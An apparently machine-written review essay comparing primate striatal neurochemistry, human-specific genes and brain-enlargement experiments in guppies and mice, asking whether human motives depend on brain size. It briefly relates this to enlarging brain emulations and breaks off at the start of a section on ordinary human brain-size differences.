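Dopamine reaches the striatum along fibres from neurons in the midbrain. When dopamine rises, rewards become stronger incentives and individuals are more willing to work for them, according to *The anatomy of apathy*, a review of the brain circuits behind motivation. Wanting a reward more is different from enjoying it more, and *Our evolved unique pleasure circuit makes humans different from apes* describes a long controversy over how closely dopamine is linked to pleasure itself.

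Serotonin and acetylcholine in the striatum seem to affect how animals treat each other. Scientific American's *Cocktail of Brain Chemicals May Be a Key* links high serotonin in the striatum to more social control and less aggression, and high acetylcholine in the same region to more aggression. This account is simplified, because striatal acetylcholine also contributes to learning and memory.

Neuropeptide Y (NPY) is a small protein that acts in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum most closely involved in reward. *Hedonic eating, obesity, and addiction result from increased neuropeptide Y* (Raghanti, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which extra NPY there made rodents prefer fatty food, drink more alcohol and behave less anxiously.

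### The human profile in the striatum

Mary Ann Raghanti, an anthropologist at Kent State University, has led much of the work comparing these chemicals across primates. In *A neurochemical hypothesis for the origin of hominids*, Raghanti, Edler and colleagues (2018) examined all four in the striatum of humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and monkeys. Their tissue came from 38 individuals of six species, about six brains per species, according to vechnayamolodost.ru (2018), a Russian popular-science site. They cut the striatum into thin sections and stained them with dyes that bind to particular molecules.

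"A neurochemical hypothesis for the origin of hominids" reports that humans have high dopamine, serotonin and NPY, and low acetylcholine. It proposes that this profile makes people respond more to their surroundings, especially to social cues, and so promotes conformity, empathy and altruism.

Humans share part of this profile with other apes. Scientific American reports that chimpanzees and gorillas also have more striatal serotonin than other primates. Chimpanzees, but not gorillas, share our high NPY in the dorsal striatum (the caudate and putamen). The remaining differences are in dopamine and acetylcholine. Kent State's *Dramatic Change in Brain Chemistry May Have Initiated Human Evolution* describes their levels as essentially reversed in humans compared with other primates.

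"Levels" is a loose word for these measurements. Researchers in this field usually study dopamine by staining tyrosine hydroxylase, an enzyme that neurons need to make dopamine, and estimating the total length of the stained fibres. That length indicates how much fibre could deliver dopamine, but not how much dopamine the fibres released while the animal was alive.

The extra dopamine fibres are also limited to certain regions. In an earlier paper, *Human-specific increase in dopaminergic innervation* (2016), Raghanti's group examined five regions of the basal ganglia and found extra fibres in humans only in the medial caudate. In *The Nucleus Accumbens and Ventral Pallidum Exhibit Greater Dopaminergic Innervation in Humans* (2021), Hirter, Miller and colleagues reported denser dopamine fibres in humans than in great apes or monkeys in both the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum,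 which receives signals from the accumbens.

The evidence on acetylcholine is more mixed. A separate comparison of acetylcholine fibres and neurons found no difference between species in the medial caudate, and the differences it found elsewhere didn't match how closely the species are related. So the unusual human balance between dopamine and acetylcholine in the medial caudate seems to come from extra dopamine fibres rather than a loss of acetylcholine.

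| Feature in humans | Great apes | Unique to humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Dense dopamine fibres in the medial caudate | Less dense | Yes |
| Dense dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum | Less dense | Yes |
| Low acetylcholine in the striatum | Higher in chimpanzees and gorillas | Probably, but not in every region |
| High serotonin in the striatum | Also high in chimpanzees and gorillas | No |
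| High NPY in the caudate and putamen | Also high in chimpanzees, but not gorillas | No |
| Dense NPY fibres in the nucleus accumbens | Less dense | Yes |

### How much of the extra NPY comes with a larger brain?

A chemical difference could still be a side effect of size. The 2023 study of NPY by Raghanti and colleagues allows a rough check. They examined the nucleus accumbens in 74 brains from 13 species, including seven humans, six chimpanzees, six gorillas and four bonobos, and divided the density of NPY fibres by the density of neurons to adjust for the large differences in brain size. In the study's units, the human average was 534, the chimpanzee average was 245, and no nonhuman species averaged above 281.

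Across the primates, this ratio rose with brain weight, with an exponent of 0.18. In a brain 3.5 times as heavy as a chimpanzee's, it should therefore be

$$3.5^{0.18} \approx 1.25$$

times as high. The human ratio is 2.2 times the chimpanzee's, so growth along the primate trend accounts for only a small part of the difference. The upper end of the exponent's confidence interval, 0.31, would still give only 1.5 times.

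The statistical evidence for a human excess is weak, however. Humans have a higher ratio than the primate trend predicts for their brain size, but the P value is 0.05, the borderline of significance. Gorillas and bonobos have lower ratios than the trend predicts, with P values of 0.07 and 0.08. Some of the contrast between humans and other apes may therefore come from changes in gorillas and bonobos.

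Much of the difference in NPY fibre per neuron also comes from humans having fewer neurons in a given volume rather than more fibre. The human nucleus accumbens had about 31,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, compared with 46,000 in chimpanzees. Adjusting for these densities suggests that a cubic millimetre of human tissue contains about 1.5 times as much NPY fibre as a chimpanzee's, whereas the ratio per neuron is 2.2. Compared with bonobos, the ratio is 4.2 per neuron but only about 1.3 per cubic millimetre. These per-volume figures are approximate because they use species averages. Neuron density generally falls as primate brains get larger, and the human density fits that trend.

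The share of neurons that make NPY is also not unusually high in humans, at 1.4%, compared with 1.2% in chimpanzees and 1.9% in bonobos. The extra NPY fibre in humans must therefore come from more branching or from neurons elsewhere. One possible source is the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus, which sends NPY fibres to the nucleus accumbens and is involved in eating for pleasure. If that is the source, a structure that produces drives may have gained influence over the reward system without necessarily growing much.

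An engineer enlarging an emulation would have to choose how to set this ratio. Uniform enlargement would keep the amount of fibre per neuron constant. Under the primate trend, a brain ten times as heavy would have a ratio about 1.5 times as high, and its reward chemistry would shift as it grew.

### Dopamine-producing neurons and other cell types

Some interneurons (neurons that signal only to nearby cells) in the striatum contain the enzyme for making dopamine. In 2017, André Sousa, Nenad Sestan and colleagues found more of these cells in humans than in other primates, in a project that began as a comparison of gene activity across the brain. WRVO (2017) reported that they used 247 tissue samples from six humans, five chimpanzees and five macaques.

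Genes involved in making dopamine were among those more active in humans, so Raghanti's group counted the interneurons in 45 adult brains from nine primate species. Raghanti told Kent State that humans had more of them in the dorsal caudate and putamen than any of the other species. Similar neurons occur in the human neocortex, but Sousa and colleagues didn't find them in the neocortex of African apes.

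Even in humans these cells are rare. *Putaminal Mosaic Visualized by Tyrosine Hydroxylase Immunohistochemistry in the Human Neostriatum* reports 1.8 of them per square millimetre of caudate, against 201 of the main projection neurons. Fibres from the midbrain supply most of the striatum's dopamine, so a few more interneurons might not change the total much. They could still matter locally, but we can't tell from the counts.

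Mice are a poor model for studying these interneurons. *Conservation, alteration, and redistribution of mammalian striatal interneurons* (2024) concludes that the mouse interneurons with this enzyme are a modified form of another class, identified by the gene *TAC3*, rather than counterparts of the primate ones.

Fenna Krienen and colleagues first described *TAC3* interneurons in the striatum as specific to primates. When later researchers also examined pigs and ferrets, they found that the developing cells that give rise to this type are much older, dating back about 90 million years. Researchers who compare humans with only two or three other species could easily make the same mistake and classify an older cell type as uniquely human.

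The broadest recent comparison of the striatum's cells found few signs of a distinctively human organization. Buyukkahraman, Caglayan and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative analysis of the cellular landscape in mammalian striatum*, isolated cell nuclei from the caudate and putamen, measured which genes were active in each nucleus, and sorted the nuclei into types. They had more than 150,000 nuclei each from humans, chimpanzees and macaques, and fewer from marmosets, mice and bats.

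Most of the differences Buyukkahraman and colleagues emphasise are between primates and other mammals. For example, primates have a larger share of eccentric spiny projection neurons, whose function is unknown. The two previously unknown cell types they describe were found in bats. Neurons made up 26% of the human cells, a similar share of the chimpanzee cells, and a larger share in most of the smaller-brained species. They attribute this difference to brain size.

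These results don't rule out a change in motives. The study covers the caudate and putamen but not the nucleus accumbens, and the same type of cell can behave differently if it receives more dopamine. But the results suggest that evolution could have altered what humans want by adjusting existing cell types instead of adding new ones. Such adjustments would be easy to miss in a neuron count and easy to get wrong in an emulation, even one with the right number of neurons of each type.

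### SRGAP2C and slow synapses

Genes can also change how neurons connect without making a brain bigger. Some human gene duplications, such as *ARHGAP11B* and *NOTCH2NL*, act on the cells that produce cortical neurons and so bear on brain size. Another, *SRGAP2C*, acts mainly on synapses:

1. All mammals have an older gene, *SRGAP2A*. Its protein limits how many synapses a cortical neuron receives and helps those synapses mature.
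2. Between about 3.4 and 1 million years ago, a series of duplications in the human lineage produced incomplete copies of this gene. One of them, *SRGAP2C*, appeared about 2.4 million years ago, according to *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, and all humans now have it.
3. The copy produces a shortened protein, which binds to the original protein and blocks it.
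4. With the original blocked, cortical neurons form more synapses, both excitatory and inhibitory, and the synapses take longer to mature.

*The human-specific paralogs SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C differentially modulate SRGAP2A-dependent synaptic development* (Schmidt, Kupferman and colleagues, 2019) describes both effects as characteristic of human cortical neurons. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* finds no sign that the gene is directly involved in microcephaly (an abnormally small brain), which is consistent with the gene changing the brain's wiring more than its size.

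Synapse formation takes roughly five to ten years in humans, months in macaques and weeks in mice, according to *Exploring the singularity of human neurons* (2025). The gene *SRGAP2C* can't account for all of this difference, and the review also lists metabolism and the regulation of other genes as possible causes. In practice, the timing is also linked to brain size, because *SRGAP2C* appeared at about the time brains in the human lineage were starting to get larger.

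A slower timetable for synapse development could affect goals without changing any drive. Children are still forming large numbers of synapses at age five, while adults are teaching them what counts as a fair share and whose approval matters. The same inborn wish for company could then lead to quite different goals in Lamalera and among the Hadza. This is speculation, but it would help explain why human goals vary so much between cultures.

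The known behavioural effect of *SRGAP2C* in animals is on learning. In 2021 Ewoud Schmidt, Franck Polleux and colleagues reported that mice with the gene were better at learning to tell textures apart with their whiskers. That is a gain in capacity, in this report's terms, and we can't tell from it whether the mice wanted anything different.

### The human version of NOVA1 in mice

NOVA1 is a protein that helps neurons edit RNA, the working copies of their genes, before they use it to build other proteins. Almost everyone alive has a version that differs at a single position from the one in most other mammals. *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (Tajima, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) reports this version in all but six of 650,058 human sequences. Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct groups of humans, had the older version. Neanderthal brains were about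 as large as ours, so the newer version can't be what made human brains large.

Tajima and colleagues altered the mouse gene so that it produced the human protein. The mice grew normally, and their brains were a normal size for their bodies. The human protein bound RNA as strongly as the mouse protein, but midbrain neurons edited 720 stretches of RNA differently. These differences affected four of 22 genes linked to vocal behaviour, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

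The team then recorded the ultrasonic calls that week-old pups make when separated from their mothers and that adult males make to females in heat.

| Test | Mice with the human variant, compared with ordinary mice |
|---|---|
| Number of pup calls | 63 a minute against 78, not a significant difference |
| Form of pup calls | Simple calls quieter; some calls with jumps in pitch rarer, and more of the jumping calls high-pitched |
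| Mothers' response to recorded pup calls | No preference for either kind of pup |
| Number of adult male calls | 166 a minute against 145, not a significant difference |
| Form of adult male calls | Long simple calls lower-pitched; high calls with jumps more variable in pitch |
| Movement and spatial working memory | No difference |

The variant had a clearer effect on how the mice called than on how much they called. A pup that calls for its mother is acting on a drive for contact, and a weaker or stronger drive ought to alter the number of calls before it alters their pitch. The experiment could have missed a moderate change in the number of calls, though, because the pups' averages and standard errors are compatible with anything from a slight increase to a drop of about 40%. A drive can also change without affecting calls, and only tests of choice or effort would detect that.

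A related gene, *FOXP2*, provides the most direct link between a human genetic change and reward chemistry. People with only one working copy have trouble producing sequences of speech sounds. The human version of the protein differs from the chimpanzee's in two places. In mice, the human version alters dopamine in the striatum but not serotonin, and makes synapses there more changeable, as *The Dopamine System and Automatization of Movement Sequences* describes.

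The dopamine findings seem to conflict, however, because mice with human *FOXP2* have less dopamine in the inner part of the dorsal striatum, while humans have more dopamine fibres in the medial caudate. The extra fibres might compensate for a lower dopamine output, or a mouse brain might respond to the gene differently. In either case, the number of fibres in a slice of tissue isn't enough to show how a human gene affects human motives.

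### From chemistry to motives

Hirter and colleagues summarise a proposed link between dopamine and social behaviour, in which higher dopamine in the striatum goes with more activity in its ventral part and with behaviour that follows outside cues, including cooperation and conformity. Lower dopamine goes with more activity in the dorsal part and with behaviour that follows the individual's own goals. On this account, evolution made humans unusually responsive to each other by moving them towards the high-dopamine pattern.

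This would fit the finding that two-year-olds tend to copy the majority while apes keep to their own methods. It fits less well with children's apparent wish to see someone helped, regardless of who does the helping. That wish seems to be a concern for what happens to the other person, which following social cues wouldn't be enough to produce.

Dopamine's general effects are also too broad to explain a mainly social difference. If dopamine makes people want rewards more and work harder for them, extra dopamine should make them keener on food and novelty as well as company. Raghanti and colleagues accept something like this in their 2023 paper, which uses the human chemistry of the nucleus accumbens to explain obesity and addiction, and suggests that it also made our reward system responsive to sport, art and music. But humans and chimpanzees seem to differ mostly in how they treat members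 of their own species. Something besides a general increase in wanting must explain that, perhaps different connections from the cortex or a long childhood among people who reward cooperation.

The evidence that NPY affects social behaviour is better in one respect, because it includes experiments. Mice that received NPY in the nucleus accumbens became more sociable, although they may just have been less anxious. The primate data show no obvious link between NPY and social behaviour. Owl monkeys and marmosets, which tend to live in pairs or close family groups, had two of the lowest ratios of NPY fibres to neurons, at 128 and 114. Capuchins and pigtailed macaques, which live in larger groups without lasting pairs, were both near 280. Bonobos are reputed to be more tolerant than chimpanzees, but their ratio was only about half as high. None of these differences was significant, and the social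 categories are crude, so this is a weak test.

All these comparisons use brains from dead individuals, so they leave the direction of cause open. In the 2023 study, the human brains came from brain banks and the ape brains from zoos and research institutions. The people had lived in human company and eaten human food, and such experience can change the brain. The difference in dopamine fibres could therefore be partly a result of how people live rather than a cause of it. That seems less likely for such a large difference, but small samples of captive apes can't rule it out.

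Fibre density also doesn't show moment-to-moment changes in dopamine. *Cognitive engagement induces area-specific fingerprints of dopamine, acetylcholine, serotonin, glutamate and GABA* (2026) measured chemicals directly in the head of the caudate. Dopamine rose when the subjects worked on a task, and its concentration alone distinguished work from rest 69% of the time. Two brains with identical fibres could therefore have quite different amounts of dopamine during a decision about whether to share.

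The anthropologist Clifford Jolly, who wasn't involved in the 2018 study, told Scientific American that the link with temperament "remains a hypothesis, although a strongly-founded one". The human excess of dopamine fibres is fairly well supported, since it appeared in more than one region. But the claim that this excess produces empathy or conformity seems weaker than "strongly-founded", because no one has shown that primates with more of these fibres behave that way.

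Raghanti and her colleague Owen Lovejoy planned to look for such evidence by studying the brains of apes whose behaviour people had recorded during their lives. They expected more monogamous primates to have more dopamine, and more territorial and aggressive ones to have more acetylcholine. Comparing individuals of the same species would be especially useful, because their brain sizes and most of their genes would be nearly the same. For instance, some groups of sanctuary chimpanzees give each other much more juice than other groups do. If the more generous chimpanzees had denser dopamine fibres, the hypothesis would be more plausible, though their generosity might have caused the difference in fibres.

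Only an experiment could settle the direction of causation. Researchers could change the density of dopamine or NPY fibres in an animal, keep its anxiety and appetite for food constant, and see whether it gave up more to help a companion. A better experiment would be to find the genetic change behind the extra human fibres and put it into another species, as Tajima and colleagues did with NOVA1. If those animals became more generous while their brains stayed the same size, that would show that a change in chemistry is enough to change a drive.

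## Genes and breeding experiments that enlarge animal brains

The reverse experiment would be to enlarge an animal's brain, leave its chemistry alone, and see whether it wanted anything different. Researchers have come closest by giving animals human DNA that makes them produce more neurons, and by breeding animals for heavier brains. They mostly wanted to know whether the animals became smarter. But three projects, one on fish and two on mice, also measured fear or stress, and in all three the animals with larger brains seemed calmer.

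### How the cortex gets its neurons

Mature neurons don't divide, so the size of a cortex depends on how often progenitors, the cells that produce neurons, divide beforehand. The main progenitors are stem cells called radial glia, which line the fluid-filled cavities of the embryo's brain. As *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* explains, a radial glial cell usually divides into another radial glial cell and a more specialised basal progenitor. The basal progenitor settles farther from the cavity and can divide again before its descendants become neurons. The embryo makes the neurons of the cortex's deep layers first and those of the upper layers later, when it relies more on basal progenitors.

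The effect of extra cell divisions therefore depends on which cells divide. Suppose a simplified cortex starts with 1,000 radial glia. Each produces ten deep-layer neurons and then ten basal progenitors, and each basal progenitor divides into two upper-layer neurons.

| Change | Deep-layer neurons | Upper-layer neurons | Upper-layer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 20,000 | 67% |
| Radial glia double in number before they start | 20,000 | 40,000 | 67% |
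| Basal progenitors divide once more | 10,000 | 40,000 | 80% |

This matters for drives because deep-layer neurons send most of the cortex's signals to the structures below it, while upper-layer neurons mainly connect parts of the cortex to each other. More basal progenitors would mostly increase communication within the cortex. Primates seem to have evolved in this direction. According to *Functional synergy of a human-specific and an ape-specific metabolic regulator*, about 90% of basal progenitors in mice are a type that divides little, while in primates half are basal radial glia, which divide much more.

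The human DNA in these experiments acts at several points in the process:

| Human DNA | Where it acts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *NOTCH2NLB*, one of the *NOTCH2NL* genes | Radial glia beside the cavity | They make more of themselves |
| *NBPF14* | The same cells | More of their offspring move away and become basal radial glia |
| *ARHGAP11B* | Mainly basal progenitors | They become more numerous and divide more |
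| HARE5 | Radial glia | They make more of themselves early on and more neurons later |

Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025) worked out the first two roles in *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*. They injected the genes into progenitors from embryonic mice and added them to chimpanzee organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. With both genes, the tissue made more basal progenitors without depleting its radial glia. The experiments used developing tissue, so there was no behaviour to observe.

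### ARHGAP11B in mice, ferrets and marmosets

*ARHGAP11B* arose about five million years ago as an incomplete copy of an older gene, and a later mutation gave its protein a new ending. The protein works in the mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, and changes what fuel the progenitors use, according to *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis*.

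Four experiments have tested it in animals:

| Animal | How it received the gene | Effect on the cortex | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse embryos (2015) | Temporarily, in some cells | More basal progenitors, sometimes a larger area; folds in about half of cases | Not tested |
| Ferrets (2018) | Temporarily, in some cells | More basal radial glia, a longer period of neuron production, more upper-layer neurons | Not tested |
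| Marmoset fetuses (2020) | Permanently, at roughly natural levels | Larger and folded, with more upper-layer neurons | None to test before birth |
| Mice raised to adulthood (2021) | Permanently, at roughly natural levels | Larger, with more upper-layer neurons | Learning, memory and anxiety |

The ferret results matter because mice have so few basal radial glia. Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) found that ARHGAP11B markedly increased these cells in ferrets, which it had not done in mice (*Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*). The marmoset is a monkey, so its response is the most relevant to human evolution. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* describes the changes in the marmoset's cortex as the hallmarks of neocortical expansion. An adult marmoset with an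 enlarged cortex would be a much better subject than a mouse for tests of social motives, but the experiment ended before birth.

Only the 2021 mice lived long enough for behavioural tests. *Human-specific gene makes mice smarter*, from MPI-CBG, the Max Planck institute in Dresden where the work took place, describes four tests of learning and memory. In one, a group of mice lived in a cage with water bottles at the corners. The researchers then limited the water to one corner and changed the corner every day, so the mice had to learn the pattern. Mice with the human gene made fewer mistakes than ordinary mice.

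The mice with the larger cortex also spent longer in the brightly lit centre of an open arena, which ordinary mice tend to avoid by staying near the edges. Researchers usually interpret this as lower anxiety. The larger cortex could have weakened the drive to avoid danger, or it could have helped the mice work out sooner that the arena was safe. Total time in the centre can't distinguish between these explanations. Comparing the first few seconds with later minutes would help, as would testing how the mice respond to the smell of a real predator.

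Xing, Kubik-Zahorodna and colleagues (2021), in *Expression of human-specific ARHGAP11B in mice leads to neocortex expansion*, attribute "some" of the changes in behaviour to the larger cortex, and give the improved memory as their example, not the reduced anxiety. *Genes and Mechanisms Involved in the Generation and Amplification of Basal Radial Glial Cells* notes that in humans, ARHGAP11B is active in progenitors but not in neurons. That makes a direct effect on the adult brain less likely, but changing the progenitors altered the mix of neurons as well as their number. MPI-CBG mentions no test of sociability, appetite or care for pups, and gives no figure for how much the cortex grew.

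### HARE5

HARE5 is an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that controls how active a gene is. It controls *FZD8*, a gene that makes progenitors more responsive to a chemical growth signal called WNT. HARE5 is one of about 3,000 human accelerated regions, which stayed nearly the same in other mammals but changed quickly in the human lineage. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* notes that researchers know little about what most of these regions do.

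In 2015, Debra Silver's group at Duke University made mice with an extra copy of the mouse *FZD8* gene, controlled by either the human or the chimpanzee version of HARE5. National Geographic reported that with the human version, progenitors took nine hours to divide instead of the usual 12, and brains were on average 12% larger than with the chimpanzee version. But *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* points out that the researchers hadn't controlled where in the genome the extra DNA ended up, which can affect how active a gene is.

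The group's newer experiment avoids this problem. In *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis* (2025), Liu, Mosti and colleagues replaced the mouse's own HARE5 with the human one. The enlargement was smaller than before, at 6.5% according to The Debrief. In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, one referee of the first version put it at about 6%, while another put it at 2–3% and called it "extremely mild".

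The same referee objected that the researchers had measured neurons as a share of all cells, which could rise just because there were fewer other cells. The researchers then counted neurons per unit of area. In three-week-old mice, the neurons were still denser than normal, while the number of glial cells hadn't changed significantly. In newborn mice, the new count no longer showed a significant difference in neuron density. Under the rodent scaling rule, neurons in a larger cortex would be less dense.

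Liu and colleagues also recorded activity in the living mice and found that regions of the cortex worked more independently of each other. Sparser connections would have that effect. They found no measurable change in the total number of synapses in the one area they examined, and note that each neuron might therefore have fewer synapses. Growth of a few per cent may be enough to make processing more local, although the enhancer could have affected the wiring in another way.

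None of this is evidence about what the mice wanted. The Debrief reported in 2025 that the researchers had not yet determined whether the change affected cognition or memory, and motives would need further tests.

### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Breeding avoids inserting a foreign gene and lets researchers test many ordinary, healthy adults. Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and colleagues bred guppies, small freshwater fish, from wild ancestors caught in Trinidad. Nobody can weigh a guppy's brain without killing the fish, so they selected parents after they had already bred. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the procedure:

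1. They set up three separate populations of 75 pairs and let each pair produce at least two clutches.
2. They killed the parents, weighed their brains, and compared each brain with the weight expected for a fish of that length.
3. They added the two parents' deviations together. If the father's brain was 0.2 milligrams heavier than expected and the mother's 0.1 milligrams lighter, the pair scored +0.1.
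4. They used the offspring of the top quarter of pairs to start a large-brained line, and those of the bottom quarter to start a small-brained one. In later generations they bred from the 30 most extreme pairs in each direction.

Using three pairs of lines guards against chance, because an accidental change in one line is unlikely to recur in the other two. By the fifth generation, the large-brained fish had brains 15.4% heavier for their body length and 11.9% more neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*.

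The larger brains helped with some kinds of learning. Large-brained females did better on a task involving numbers. In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task*, males had to navigate a maze to reach a female, and those with larger brains improved faster over two weeks. This is more likely a difference in ability than in desire, because the large-brained males tended, if anything, to take longer than the small-brained males at the start. Brain size didn't predict how well females learned when the rewarded option kept switching.

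Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) provide the main evidence on temperament. In *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, they tested fish from lines that differed by 9% in relative brain size.

| Measure | Large-brained guppies compared with small-brained |
|---|---|
| Settling down in a new arena | Faster in both sexes |
| Exploring, with winding rather than straight swimming | Increased faster in both sexes |
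| Time in the open centre of the arena | Increased faster in females; no difference in males |
| Cortisol (a stress hormone) in undisturbed fish | No difference |
| Cortisol after 30 minutes in a small, brightly lit beaker | Lower |
| Eating an unfamiliar food | Less often |
| Swimming speed and endurance | No difference |

Large-brained females settled down moderately faster than small-brained females. Guppies that panic in a new place swim fast around the walls, so a drop in distance means they are calming down. In the model Kotrschal and colleagues fitted, a tenfold increase in time in the arena reduced the distance swum to about 50% of its earlier value in small-brained females and about 41% in large-brained females.

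Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that a fish with greater cognitive ability needs less time to assess a new place, or copes better with what might happen there. If so, its fear drive is intact, and it calms down because it has learned more. The cortisol result is consistent with this, because half an hour is long enough for a fish to discover that nothing is attacking it. But one measurement after 30 minutes can't distinguish a fish that recovered quickly from one that was never very alarmed.

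The food test is harder to explain this way, because a fish that was better at judging new things should have accepted a harmless food sooner. The researchers offered sinking pellets to fish that had always eaten from the surface or the open water. Under their model, a typical small-brained female ate the pellets about 90% of the time and a large-brained female 78%. For males the figures were 42% and 22%. Kotrschal and colleagues call the result puzzling and suggest that large-brained fish form stronger routines, which free their brains for other tasks. The large-brained fish might also have been less hungry or more wary of strange food, and either would be a difference in a drive.

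### Mice bred for brain weight

Researchers in Moscow have bred mice for large or small brains relative to body weight in three successive experiments. *Cognitive Test Solution in Mice with Different Brain Weights after Atomoxetine* (Perepelkina and Poletaeva, 2023) reports that the large-brained mice did better on simple logic and learning tasks, while the small-brained mice were more anxious and reacted more strongly to stress. In the third experiment, differences in brain weight and behaviour remained long after selection stopped.

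Their newest experiment shows how easily drives and ability can be confused in tests. A mouse starts in a brightly lit box and can escape to a dark one through an underpass. At the hardest stages, it has to pull out a plug that blocks the underpass. Untreated large-brained mice often managed this, but none of the untreated small-brained mice did at the first of these stages. The researchers gave other mice atomoxetine, a drug that raises levels of the neuromodulator noradrenaline. Some of the small-brained mice then solved the problem, but fewer large-brained mice solved it with the drug than without it.

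Perepelkina and Poletaeva think the drug may have made the large-brained mice less afraid of the light and so given them less reason to leave it. Anyone who counted only solutions would have concluded that the drug had made the mice less intelligent.

Because the drug affected the two lines in opposite ways, Perepelkina and Poletaeva also suspect that the lines differ in the noradrenaline fibres running from the brainstem to the forebrain, but they haven't examined the fibres. If they are right, breeding for brain weight also changed the mice's brain chemistry, and the difference in anxiety may be due to that change rather than to brain size.

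### Weaker fear or better judgement?

Animals in all three projects showed less fear and stress, which is the main evidence against the claim that a larger brain keeps the same motives. The projects used two very different species and two methods of enlargement, so the result is probably not a coincidence. But it counts against the claim only if the fear drive itself became weaker. If the animals just became better at recognising when they were safe, only their capacity changed, not their drives.

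The guppies' behaviour near predators slightly favours better judgement over a general loss of fear. Guppies often swim up to a predator to inspect it, and less fearful fish should do so more. In *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, large-brained females inspected predators less often, and they came closer only when in a group of four. They also responded to an unfamiliar object as small-brained females did. But a fish that learns more from each look needs fewer looks, so the less frequent inspections don't prove that fear was unchanged.

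Another set of guppy lines, bred for the relative size of the telencephalon alone, provides some support for the claim. The telencephalon is the front part of the brain, which in mammals includes the cortex and amygdala. *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* found no effect on how the fish moved as a group, and earlier tests had found none on boldness. The group-movement result is one of the few on social motives, though other apes share our drive to stay with a group.

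Selecting guppies for larger brains also changed the males' sexual traits, presumably because some of the same genes affect both. Those genes could influence fear or appetite directly. Using three pairs of lines doesn't rule this out, because the same side effect would appear in all of them.

The enlargements were also tiny compared with the one in human evolution. A brain would have to grow by 6% more than 20 times in succession to become 3.5 times as large. No single piece of human DNA is likely to produce that much growth. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* notes that only a few human-specific genes are known to have large effects on the cortex, and that many small changes in how shared genes work probably contributed. A large enlargement could change motives even if a small one did not, particularly if the balance between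 the cortex and the rest of the brain matters.

None of these experiments found a new drive in an animal with a larger brain. This supports the claim only weakly, because the researchers looked mainly at fear, exploration and learning. They didn't test whether the animals would work harder for food or company, take better care of their young, or give anything up for a companion.

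## Cases in which brain size and motives can be told apart

The enlarged guppies and mice were never tested for generosity, but brain size and motives can also be compared without a breeding programme. Some people have brains much smaller or larger than average, and some animals differ a lot in how they treat each other but hardly at all in brain size. If human motives depend on having a large brain, people with very small brains should have lost some of those motives, and small-brained animals should lack them.

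### People with very small brains

In genetic primary microcephaly, mutations reduce the number of neurons the embryo's brain produces, and head circumference is more than three standard deviations below average. *Whole exome sequencing identifies a novel homozygous frameshift mutation* lists 17 genes that can cause it, most commonly *ASPM*. Adults with *ASPM* mutations are usually about average height, so their brains are small relative to their bodies.

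In 1867 the naturalist Carl Vogt argued that people with microcephaly were throwbacks to an ape ancestor. Geneticists still often give a brain volume of around 400 cm³ for severe cases, about the size of a chimpanzee's. Brain scans suggest many cases are less extreme. *Genetic Primary Microcephalies* reports that people with *ASPM* mutations have about half the normal volume of neocortex, while the cerebellum, brainstem and basal ganglia shrink less and the hippocampus is nearly normal. If the white matter under the neocortex also halves, Herculano-Houzel's average masses imply a brain of roughly 750 to 890 grams, about twice as heavy as a chimpanzee's.

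*The molecular landscape of ASPM mutations in primary microcephaly* (Nicholas, Swanson and colleagues, 2008) describes the brains of people with *ASPM* mutations as small but structurally normal. The scans show, however, that the neocortex shrinks more than the basal ganglia. This helps the comparison with apes, because the brain as a whole grew much more than the striatum did between chimpanzees and humans. The brains of people with these mutations are therefore somewhat closer to an ape's in proportions as well as in size. But the structures behind drives keep more of their normal size, so the case can't show what would happen if those shrank too.

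The clearest behavioural evidence comes from language. Most people with microcephaly have a mild to severe intellectual disability and start to speak late, according to *Whole Exome Sequencing Identifies Three Novel Mutations in the ASPM Gene*, though a few with mild microcephaly have normal abilities. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, even when people raise and train them. Viki, a chimpanzee two psychologists raised in their home in the late 1940s, could produce only about four words after years of training. Speech is mostly a capacity, but people also use it to tell each other things for no reward, and the urge to do this is one of the better candidates for a human drive.

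Clinicians have written much less about what people with microcephaly want. They have described some patients as friendly and cheerful and others as hyperactive or aggressive, usually in a phrase or two. Nobody seems to have given these patients the tests of helping, sharing and fairness that psychologists have given to children and apes. These tests would be worth doing, because the ones designed for two-year-olds need little language or reasoning.

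However, it would be hard to know which differences brain size caused. *Large Phenotypic Variation of Individuals from a Family* describes relatives with the same *ASPM* mutation who differed in how disabled they were and whether they had epilepsy. Those with more severe abnormalities on their brain scans were worse affected. Aggression or withdrawal in such a person could be due to seizures, medication or frustration at not being understood. Upbringing could instead hide differences caused by brain size, since these children grow up in human families who talk to them and reward them for helping.

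Even so, the case counts against the idea that human motives depend on having a human-sized brain. If children with half the usual neocortex showed no wish to share things with people, families and doctors would surely have noticed, and the clinical descriptions contain nothing like that. This evidence is weaker than a test result.

### Ordinary differences between people

Healthy people whose brains differ in size are a closer match for an enlarged emulation, since their brains all have the normal human design. Researchers have now scanned enough of them to estimate even weak relationships with brain size.

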